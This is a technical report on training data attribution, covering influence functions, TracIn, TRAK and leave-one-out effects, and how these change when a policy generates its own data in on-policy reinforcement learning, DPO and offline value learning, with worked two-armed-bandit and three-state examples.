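# Training data attribution with fixed and self-generated data: what offline reinforcement learning and DPO show about on-policy training

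## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Engineers use it to debug models, find mislabelled or poisoned examples, and choose data for the next training run. Researchers developed most attribution methods for supervised learning, where the dataset is assembled before training and doesn't change during it.

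OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an effort to trace an odd behaviour to its source in training. The company's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The investigators compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. They found that a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the creature outputs in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The investigators also found many more examples containing goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and the company suspects a loop in which a model's own outputs become training data.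 OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data.

A search for the word "goblin" could find those examples, but it could not show how much each one contributed to the behaviour, and many unwanted behaviours have no keyword to search for. *Predictive data debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that training on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference comparisons, raised general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. Dolci is too large for a person to read through and find the comparisons that caused this.

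### Policies, rewards and rollouts

A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a game-playing agent, the actions are moves. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the actions are the possible responses.

A *reward* is a numerical score for what the policy did. It can come from a game's points, a program that checks answers, or a second model trained to imitate human judgements. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that behaviour with high reward becomes more likely.

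A *rollout* is one sequence of actions, or one response, sampled from the policy, together with the reward it received.

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed log of behaviour, such as a person's driving or an older policy's moves. Deleting one record leaves the others unchanged. The same is true of direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed dataset of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. DPO trains the policy on these pairs with a classification-like loss, without sampling anything during training.

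*On-policy training* updates the policy on rollouts sampled from its current version. In each round, the policy fills a buffer with rollouts, several updates use that buffer, and the changed policy fills the next one. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the buffer used in proximal policy optimization (PPO). Each record holds a state, an action, a reward, the log-probability that the policy gave the action, and estimates of the state's value and the action's *advantage*. The advantage is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common for language models, computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. In both algorithms, a record also affects which data the policy collects later, but the standard definitions of attribution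 assume that it does not.

### The leave-one-out effect

Attribution starts from a number to explain, the *attribution target* $f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The target might be the log-probability of an action, the loss on a test example, or the expected return, which is the total reward the policy collects on average. The *leave-one-out effect* of a training example $z$ is the change in the target when someone removes $z$ and repeats the training:

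$$\text{LOO}(z) = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

The effect of $z$ is the value of $f$ without $z$ minus its value with $z$, and this order determines what the sign means. If $f$ is the log-probability of a sentence about goblins, a negative effect means that the sentence becomes less likely without $z$, so $z$ encouraged it, and a positive effect means that $z$ discouraged it. If $f$ is a test loss, a positive effect means that the loss is higher without $z$, so $z$ was a useful example. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts in this order for reinforcement learning. Other papers use the opposite order, so this report reverses the sign of their results.

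Measuring the effect for every example would take one training run per example, so nearly all of the field's work is on estimating it.

### The influence function

The oldest estimate comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. Suppose that training minimizes the average loss over $n$ examples,

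$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta),$$

and that $R$ is smooth and strictly convex, so that it has exactly one minimum, $\hat\theta$. Removal is all or nothing, and calculus needs something continuous. So give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and let $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ be the minimum of $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original model. At $\varepsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's own term in the average, and $z$ is gone.

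At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero as well. Writing $H$ for the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$ (the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature), the derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$ is

$$H \,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

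Moving $\varepsilon$ from $0$ to $-1/n$ along this straight line changes the parameters by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The chain rule turns that into a change in the target:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

One gradient gives the direction in which $z$ moves the parameters, and the other shows which parameter changes affect the target. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the remaining data constrain the parameters. In directions where that constraint is weak, one example can shift the parameters a long way.

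The average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a case small enough to check by hand. It is the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the mean of $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$ over the four numbers. The average is 4 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives an estimated change of $(4-10)/4 = -1.5$ for removing the 10. The actual average without the 10 is 2, a change of $-2$. The estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, because the formula is a linear approximation and removing an example is not an infinitesimal change. In this problem the ratio of the estimated change to the actual change is $(n-1)/n$, so the relative error approaches zero as the dataset grows.

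Nobody can directly invert the Hessian $H$ of a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead used products of $H$ with single vectors, which take about as much computation as a gradient. On logistic regression for handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. On a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, they correlated at 0.86. This second check covered the 100 most influential examples, and each retraining started from the already trained parameters, a choice whose importance became clear only later.

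### TracIn

Convergence plays no part in TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced. It leaves the dataset alone and follows the target through training. A gradient step on $z$ at learning rate $\eta_t$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, which changes the target by roughly $-\eta_t \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. Undoing the step would change it by the same amount in the other direction. With batches of $b$ examples, TracIn adds these amounts over all the steps that used $z$:

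$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t:\, z\in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

In practice one sums over a few saved checkpoints instead of every step.

The formula contains no curvature and no later updates. Had the model skipped $z$ at step $t$, it would have reached step $t+1$ with different parameters, computed a different gradient there, and so on to the end. An older estimator, SGD-influence, keeps track of this. As Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, write it, the contribution of one step is

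$$\eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_s H_s)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where each factor carries the displacement through one later update and $H_s$ is the curvature at that step. Replace every factor with the identity matrix $I$, take the target's gradient at step $t$ instead of at the end, and TracIn remains.

Garima and colleagues did not intend TracIn to imitate leave-one-out retraining, which they argued can miss the influence of repeated examples. If a dataset holds two near-copies of an example, deleting either one changes nothing, even though the two together may matter a great deal. The same problem would arise with goblins that appear in thousands of fine-tuning examples. In the idealized form of TracIn, with one example per step, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in test loss over training, so copies share the credit. On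 an image dataset with deliberately wrong labels, TracIn recovered more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of its ranking, compared with less than half for the competing methods. This result is useful, but it does not establish that the scores predict what retraining would do.

### Scoring the scores

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) in *TRAK*, and most later work relies on it to test attribution methods. An evaluator draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the target. The evaluator then predicts each result by adding up the attribution method's scores. If each score estimates the effect of removing an example, the predicted change is the sum of the scores for the examples left out. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and measured results, averaged over the test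 examples. A value of 1 means that the method ordered the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Because only the order counts, a method isn't penalized if its scores are all too large or too small by the same factor.

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect than removing one, so it is easier to measure. But it requires assuming that the effects of individual examples add up, which is false for near-copies. The measurement is also noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates the randomness of retraining, which can give different outputs for the same subset, from the randomness of the attribution method itself. Either can lower the correlation, so a low LDS does not by itself show that the method is faulty.

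By this measure, Park and colleagues found that influence functions and gradient-similarity scores performed weakly on standard image and language networks. Their method, TRAK, replaces the network with a linear approximation, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. It matched methods that need thousands of trained models, while using a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that the linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, although using too few projections can remove this ability. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many neural networks.

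### Why the true effect is uncertain

The definition of the leave-one-out effect treats $\theta_{-z}$ as one model, but training usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so the same dataset yields many models. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out effects between runs that differed in random seed, example order or batch size. The average correlations were below 0.15 in every comparison. The effects were measured by retraining, so a better estimator could not have raised these correlations.

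Fixing one source of randomness does little to reduce the variance between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) controlled initialization, data order and image augmentation separately on a standard image task. In long training runs, varying any one of them produced as much variance as varying all three. Fixing every source does not fully solve the problem either, because with a constant batch size, deleting one example can shift every later example to a different place in the schedule.

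A neural network's loss is non-convex and has many minima, and the influence function describes how the nearest one moves when the training data changes. Bae and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), point out that this corresponds to retraining from the current optimum, as Koh and Liang did with their convolutional network. Retraining from scratch may end in a different minimum. The estimate is also less accurate where the loss curves sharply, as *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found for networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

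Finally, most large models stop training before they reach a minimum, so the gradient is not zero, although the derivation above set it to zero. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) shows that interpreting the influence function as an average over training runs requires treating all the checkpoints, and their Hessians, as identical. It argues instead for measuring an example's influence within one specific run, where that influence depends on when the example was used in training.

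### Comparing distributions of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, includes the randomness of training in its definition of influence. Training on a dataset produces a probability distribution over models, and so over values of the target. Removing an example changes that distribution, and the example's influence is some measure of the change. The difference in means gives the averaged leave-one-out effect. A difference in variance, or the Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other), can identify other examples as influential. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour barely changed the average but made the retrained models' predictions differ sharply from one another.

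On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and true leave-one-out results when they compared them seed by seed, but a clear correlation between the means over seeds. They also proved, under conditions much weaker than convexity, that differentiating through a long training run converges to the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. When they removed 5,000 images from a training set, choosing the images by their average predicted effect over ten models improved accuracy more than choosing them separately for each seed.

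*f-INE* (2025) turns the same idea into a hypothesis test, in which an example is more influential the easier it is to tell whether training included it.

A developer whose model misbehaves wants to know about that model, not just the average. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom hold all the randomness fixed and predict how one specific model would have changed. They argue that this is harder than predicting the mean, because perfect predictions for specific models would average to a perfect prediction of the mean, but a perfect prediction of the mean would not give perfect predictions for specific models.

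### How large the errors are on fixed data

Deng and colleagues measured errors in this single-run setting. They removed an example from one update, replayed the rest of the recorded training, and compared the true change in loss with the estimate. The largest correctable error came from the optimizer. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most modern models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales every parameter's step. A removed example therefore disturbs those averages as well. Deng and colleagues derived a corrected estimator, AdamW-influence, and the rank correlations with retraining rose in every setting:

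| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

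The remaining error comes mostly from the straight-line approximation. It grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of updates between the removal and the end of training. When the removal came close to the end of training, the corrected estimator ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly. The experiments cover supervised training of models with up to about a billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open question.

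MAGIC avoids the optimizer mismatch by differentiating through the updates that the training run executed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC's predictions of the effect of removing data as near-perfect. In *MathaMAGICal*, however, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found that the method can fail over a full training run. They trained language models of 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps on the smaller model, the derivative grew until 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Clipping the derivative restored finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, statistically indistinguishable from chance with twelve retrained subsets per seed. Over windows of 100 steps on the larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

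Even those accurate rankings held for only one run. When the seed, batch size or optimizer changed, the rank correlation for the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. Patterns by data type did carry over between runs, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts repeatedly over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When worked examples were deleted over eight passes through the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of data was deleted at random.

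Such a clean result may depend on how neatly the data divide. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to stop OLMo, an open language model, from learning habits such as using bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. They filtered its supervised fine-tuning data using language-model raters, probes of the model's internal activations, and gradient methods that included a scalable form of the influence function. For most of the behaviours, none of these methods beat removing examples at random. One possible reason is the near-copies that Garima and colleagues described. If many of the remaining examples teach the same habit more weakly, removing the clearest ones changes little, even when the examples are ranked correctly.

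## What changes when a policy produces its own training data?

When Rosser and Lee removed examples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, the remaining examples did not change. In on-policy training, removing an example would also change later data, because the changed policy collects the next buffer. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu and colleagues describe this as a circular dependency between data and model, and warn that the errors from ignoring it may compound over rounds. "Remove this example and repeat the training" therefore has more than one meaning, and the different meanings can give different numbers for the same example.

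### Three ways to remove an example

With a fixed dataset, deleting an example and retraining shows what the model would have been like if the dataset had never contained that example. This comparison makes sense because the dataset existed before the training run.

A policy generates its rollouts during training, so a fresh run from the start would produce different rollouts, and the one we want to leave out would not be among them. A comparison of training with and without a particular rollout therefore has to begin at the checkpoint just before the policy trained on that rollout.

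*Fixed-log replay* restores that checkpoint, skips the rollout, and repeats the later updates with all later data as recorded. This measures how much the rollout contributed through the parameter updates, given that later data. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* defines its leave-one-out effect this way to isolate the optimization effect. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole stage of training. It restarts from the last checkpoint before the stage, skips the stage, and runs the next one on the same data with the same schedule.

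The *resampled counterfactual* also restores the checkpoint and skips the rollout, but then lets the changed policy collect its own data. It shows what would have happened if the engineers had thrown the rollout away at the time. Liu and colleagues define their leave-one-out effect for reinforcement learning this way, "including the induced changes in future sampling".

The two procedures give the same result until the end of the round, because the buffer is already full. They diverge when the next buffer is collected. From then on, fixed-log replay trains a model that never learned from the deleted rollout on data from a policy that did. It is therefore the right calculation for someone who plans to retrain on stored buffers, but not for someone deciding what to filter out of a live run.

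### A policy with two arms

A policy with one parameter is small enough to work through by hand. It chooses between two arms, like a gambler choosing between two slot machines. It picks arm A with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and arm B otherwise. A pays 1 and B pays 0. Each round takes one sample and makes one update with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the log-probability of the sampled action in proportion to its reward $r$. With a step size of 2, the update is

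$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 2\,r\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\log \pi_\theta(a).$$

For arm A the derivative is $1-\sigma(\theta)$, so picking A raises $\theta$ by $2(1-\sigma(\theta))$. Picking B earns nothing and leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where the policy is equally likely to pick either arm. Suppose the policy picks A in both rounds. The first update adds $2(1-0.5) = 1$, which takes $\theta$ to 1. The policy now picks A with probability 0.731, so the second update adds $2(1-0.731) = 0.538$, and $\theta$ ends at 1.538. The attribution target is this final value of $\theta$.

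If we delete the first sample and replay the log, the parameter is still 0 when the second update arrives, and the recorded A raises it to 1. The effect of the deletion is $1 - 1.538 = -0.538$. The first sample had originally added 1, but the second update is larger when it starts from a lower $\theta$, which offsets almost half the loss. If the two samples were a fixed dataset, the result would be the same and there would be nothing more to calculate.

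In on-policy training there is more, because a policy at $\theta = 0$ picks A only half the time. The resampled counterfactual therefore has no single outcome, but one can take the average over the draws of round two:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{with the first sample:}\quad & 1 + 0.731 \times 0.538 = 1.393\\
\text{without it:}\quad & 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

The difference is $-0.893$. We can split it into two parts by considering a policy that starts round two at $\theta = 0$ but still receives A with the old probability of 0.731. Its expected final value is $0.731 \times 1 = 0.731$. Moving from 1.393 to 0.731 changes only the parameters, so the optimization effect is $-0.662$. Moving from 0.731 to 0.5 changes only the data, so the sampling effect is $-0.231$. About a quarter of the first sample's influence passes through the data the policy collects afterwards.

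| How round two gets its action | Final $\theta$ with the first sample | Final $\theta$ without it | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as recorded (fixed-log replay) | 1.538 | 1 | −0.538 |
| A with probability 0.731 in both cases | 1.393 | 0.731 | −0.662 |
| Each policy samples for itself (resampled) | 1.393 | 0.5 | −0.893 |

The first two rows differ only because the first describes a single log. If the policy had picked B in round two, the replay effect would have been $0 - 1 = -1$. Weighting the two possible logs by their probabilities gives $0.731 \times (-0.538) + 0.269 \times (-1) = -0.662$. The optimization effect is the fixed-log replay effect averaged over the logs that the original policy might have produced.

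The split also depends on which change comes first. If the data change before the parameters, the intermediate case is a policy at $\theta = 1$ that receives A with probability 0.5. Its expected final value is 1.269, which makes the sampling effect $-0.124$ and the optimization effect $-0.769$. The total is still $-0.893$. The two effects interact because an extra A adds 1 to the final value when the policy starts at $\theta = 0$ but only 0.538 when it starts at $\theta = 1$. Liu and colleagues call the effects "entangled" for this reason, although their estimator for longer runs is a first-order approximation that omits such interactions.

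### What would have happened in this run?

An average over possible runs may not satisfy a developer who wants to know how their one run would have gone. Answering that requires information that most logs don't include.

A computer can pick an arm by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing A if the number is below $\sigma(\theta)$. In the recorded run, the threshold in round two was 0.731, so a draw of 0.4 or 0.6 would give A. Without the first sample, the threshold is 0.5. If the draw was 0.4, the policy still picks A and $\theta$ ends at 1. If it was 0.6, the policy picks B and $\theta$ stays at 0. Deleting the first sample therefore changes the final $\theta$ by $-0.538$ if the draw was 0.4 and by $-1.538$ if it was 0.6, though the recorded actions and rewards are the same in both cases.

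If nobody saved the draw, we know only from a recorded A that it was below 0.731. Reusing the draw would give A again with probability $0.5/0.731 = 0.684$. A fresh draw would give A with probability 0.5, and subtracting the old draw from 1 would give A with probability 0.316. The changed policy picks A half the time overall under all three rules, so sampling from it cannot show which rule is correct.

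Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that with more than two outcomes, even reusing the same random draw does not determine which outcome would have occurred under different probabilities. In their example, four outcomes occupy successive segments of the line from 0 to 1, and the draw gives outcome 2. The probabilities of outcomes 1 to 4 then change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same draw now gives outcome 3. If the last two segments are swapped, it gives outcome 4. The order of the segments cannot be inferred from data because it does not affect the probabilities.

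Oberst and Sontag propose a convention called *Gumbel-max* sampling, which adds independent random noise to each outcome's log-probability and picks the outcome with the largest total. When the probabilities change and the noise stays the same, the outcome switches only to an alternative that has become more likely relative to the original. With two arms, this agrees with the threshold rule. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes that other mechanisms also have this property, but argues that Gumbel-max is the only natural choice under a classic model of how people choose between options.

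Some language model software already samples in an equivalent way. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes software that, when a request has a fixed seed, draws one random number per token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and emits the token with the largest result. But Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that setting the same seed is not enough to reproduce the noise, because the random numbers become misaligned when the inputs contain different numbers of tokens. They therefore save the state of the random number generator at every token. In their illustration, a model's answer is that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When "blue" is changed to "purple", the rest of the answer mentions lavender if the noise stays the same,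 but thanks the user for asking if the noise is new.

Sharing the noise helps even if you only want the average effect, because it removes some of the random difference between the two runs without changing the expected effect. In the two-armed example, the variance of the measured effect is 0.307 when the runs use independent draws and 0.162 when they share them. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a firefighting simulator built around this technique. The simulator can restore any moment of a fire, including the state of the random number generator, and replay it with a different action under the same random events. Even with 256 replays of each action, the results were too noisy to rank an agent's 20 possible actions.

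Those replays only ran to the end of an episode, with the policy frozen. Training can amplify small differences much further. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and measured how often a model that failed a puzzle admitted it. They continued training ten times from the same complete training state at step 150, keeping the order of the data and changing only the random draws for future rollouts. By step 300, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 0.11 to 0.88 across the ten continuations. That was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the median standard deviation within a test was 0.10. With that standard deviation, comparing ten continuations that include a particular rollout with ten that omit it gives a difference with a standard error of about 0.045, which may well be larger than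 the effect of one rollout among thousands.

Shared draws can't fully remove this noise. Feng and colleagues found that repeating a run with the same settings reproduced it bit for bit in all five attempts. When they changed only how the software divided each batch for processing, which should make no mathematical difference, rounding errors changed the course of training. Across six such configurations, disclosure ranged from 0.19 to 0.85, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.33 and 0.46. Deleting a rollout can also change the shape of a batch, and therefore the rounding.

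Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty on small control tasks, where they describe the signal from deleting a single record as extremely weak relative to the noise. In most of their tests, they removed 4,096 records at once and averaged 32 resampled reruns per subset. To measure single deletions in FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation game, they used 256 retraining runs.

### Reweighting the log

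Collecting new data for every deletion takes a lot of resources, and the old log may already contain the right actions in the wrong proportions. *Importance weighting* corrects the proportions by multiplying each record's contribution by a ratio: the probability of its action under the policy of interest divided by the probability under the policy that collected the record.

In the two-armed example, the weight of a recorded A in round two is $0.5/0.731 = 0.684$, so a weighted update from $\theta = 0$ ends at 0.684, where the plain replay ended at 1. A recorded B has zero reward, so its weight does not matter. Since the original policy produces an A 73.1% of the time, the average result is $0.731 \times 0.684 = 0.5$, which matches resampling without requiring new samples. The match holds only on average, because any one log gives either 0.684 or 0.

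Replaying a fixed log with this algorithm is the same as setting every weight to 1. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that an update without weights estimates the expectation under the old policy, and that its bias grows as the current policy diverges from the old one. In the example, the bias is $0.731 - 0.5 = 0.231$, which equals the sampling effect.

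The weights cause no trouble here because the log contains many choices of A, the rewarded arm. If the old policy had picked A only 5% of the time and the changed policy would pick it half the time, each A would get a weight of 10. An estimate from a single logged choice would then be 0 nineteen times out of twenty and 10 the other time, though the average would still be 0.5. If the old policy never picked A, no weight could help, because the log would contain no choices of A to reweight.

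A learned model can fill such gaps with guesses, but these may be unreliable even when the model fits the recorded data accurately. Moghaddasi trained critics, networks that predict the team's return, on the actions the firefighting agents had taken. The critics predicted returns well ($R^2$ of about 0.9), but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay.

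The variance problem is worse for language models because a response's probability, and therefore its weight, is a product over its tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token response is 1% more likely under the new policy, the response's weight is about 21,000, and if every token is 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, note that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with response length. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves upper and lower bounds of this exponential form for plain importance sampling. An exact correction for attribution over several rounds would have to multiply together the ratios for all the later rollouts, so it is rarely practical beyond a very short horizon.

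Most training systems weight each token separately, which keeps the weights manageable but makes the correction less complete. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashREINFORCE* that these weights correct the choice of each token given the text before it, but that text still follows the old policy. Their bound on the remaining error grows with the square of the drift summed over the whole response.

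PPO's objective contains a ratio of this kind, between the current probability of an action and the probability stored in the buffer. Replaying PPO on a fixed log with the stored probabilities therefore unintentionally corrects for part of the sampling effect. The correction covers the policy's actions but not the states it visits, and PPO's clipping limits it further. Two replays of the same log can give different results just because one recomputed the stored probabilities.

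### Fixed for which run, and in what unit?

DPO counts as training on fixed data, but a model usually wrote the data. In the standard procedure described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the model from the previous training stage produces two responses to each prompt, people choose between them, and the resulting pairs form a static dataset. Deleting one pair leaves the others unchanged, but if an example had been deleted from the previous stage's training data, that stage's model would have written different responses. The pairs are therefore fixed data for attribution within the DPO run, but policy-generated data for attribution across the whole pipeline.

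The open model OLMo 2 has several links of this kind. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its developers built preference pairs from the responses of 20 models, and included responses from development versions of OLMo 2. They used the pairs for DPO and to train reward models, which they then used to initialize the value network in a final stage of PPO. A preference pair could therefore affect the finished model through both DPO and the reward models, and repeating the DPO stage without that pair would measure only its effect through DPO.

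Some developers generate new pairs during DPO. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes an offline stage that uses a prepared dataset, followed by an online stage. In the online stage, the latest model generates 16 responses to each prompt, a reward model selects a pair, and the next iteration trains on it. Deleting a pair from the offline stage would change the pairs generated in the online stage, just as deleting a rollout changes later rollouts in PPO.

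Attribution also depends on the unit of data being removed. Liu and colleagues attribute influence to one use of one record in one minibatch. PPO typically passes over each buffer several times, so removing one use leaves the others in place. In GRPO, a response also affects the advantages of the other responses to its prompt. If four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.25 and each failed response has an advantage of −0.25, before any rescaling. Deleting the successful response and recomputing the average makes all the remaining advantages zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the replay keeps the stored advantages instead, the model still learns to avoid the three failures.

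Many of these complications disappear for units that the policy does not write. On-policy training has several: the prompts, the environments in which an agent acts, and the data used to train a reward model. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), for instance, estimates the influence of a training prompt on the expected reward for a set of test questions. A prompt exists before the run, so one can remove it and train again from the start. For a set of prompts $P$ and one prompt $p$, the effect on a target $f$ is

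$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta)\mid P\setminus\{p\}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta)\mid P\big],$$

where each expectation runs over everything random in training, including the rollouts. This is a comparison between two distributions of models, as in distributional attribution. It needs no matching of rollouts between runs and no convention for sharing random draws, and it includes the sampling effect automatically.

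This method takes a lot of computing time because each expectation requires many complete training runs. In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, 20 runs of the same procedure on the same data gave disclosure rates from 0.26 to 0.90, so a handful of runs with and without a prompt would give a poor estimate of its effect on disclosure. The method also combines the effects of all the responses that the policy gave to a prompt, good and bad, so it doesn't identify which response led the model to learn a habit. This is enough for some purposes. For example, part of OpenAI's remedy for the goblins was to remove a reward, which didn't require tracing individual rollouts.

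The choice of prompts can depend on the policy. Some systems select prompts for each round by how often the current policy succeeds on them, because it learns little from prompts it always or never solves. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a rule changes with the policy and does not define a fixed training distribution. Removing a prompt from the pool is still well defined if every retraining runs the selection rule again. A replay that keeps the recorded schedule of prompts would miss the removal's effect on which prompts are selected later, even if the policy generated new responses to all of them.

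## How are decisions traced to logged data in offline reinforcement learning?

Offline reinforcement learning avoids most of these difficulties because the log is fixed and the sampling effect is zero. But many offline algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action, then use their current estimates to compute the targets they train on. Deleting one record therefore changes what the algorithm learns from the others.

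### Estimates built on estimates

An offline log usually consists of *transitions*. Each one records a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The *value* $q(s,a)$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. The log rarely shows this total for the policy of interest, because a different policy collected the data. Value learning therefore combines one recorded step with its own estimate of the rest:

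$$y = r + \gamma\, q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The algorithm fits $q(s,a)$ to these targets, recomputes the targets from the new estimates, and repeats. It stops when another pass leaves the estimates unchanged, so the solution is a *fixed point*.

Take three states in a row, with only one possible action in each and a discount factor of 0.9. The log has six transitions. One goes from state 1 to state 2. From state 2, one goes on to state 3 and one ends the episode. None of these three earns a reward. The other three start in state 3 and end the episode with rewards of 10, 4 and 4. The value of each state is the average of its targets, which gives 6 for state 3, $(0.9 \times 6 + 0)/2 = 2.7$ for state 2, and $0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.43$ for state 1. Now delete the transition with the reward of 10:

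| State | Value with the transition | Value without it | Change | Change if the old targets stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 1.62 | −0.81 | 0 |

The effect spreads from the state where the deletion happened to the states that lead there. The discount shrinks it, and it shrinks again at state 2 because only half the transitions there go on to state 3. An attribution method that treated the final targets as ordinary labels would produce the last column and miss the effect on states 1 and 2.

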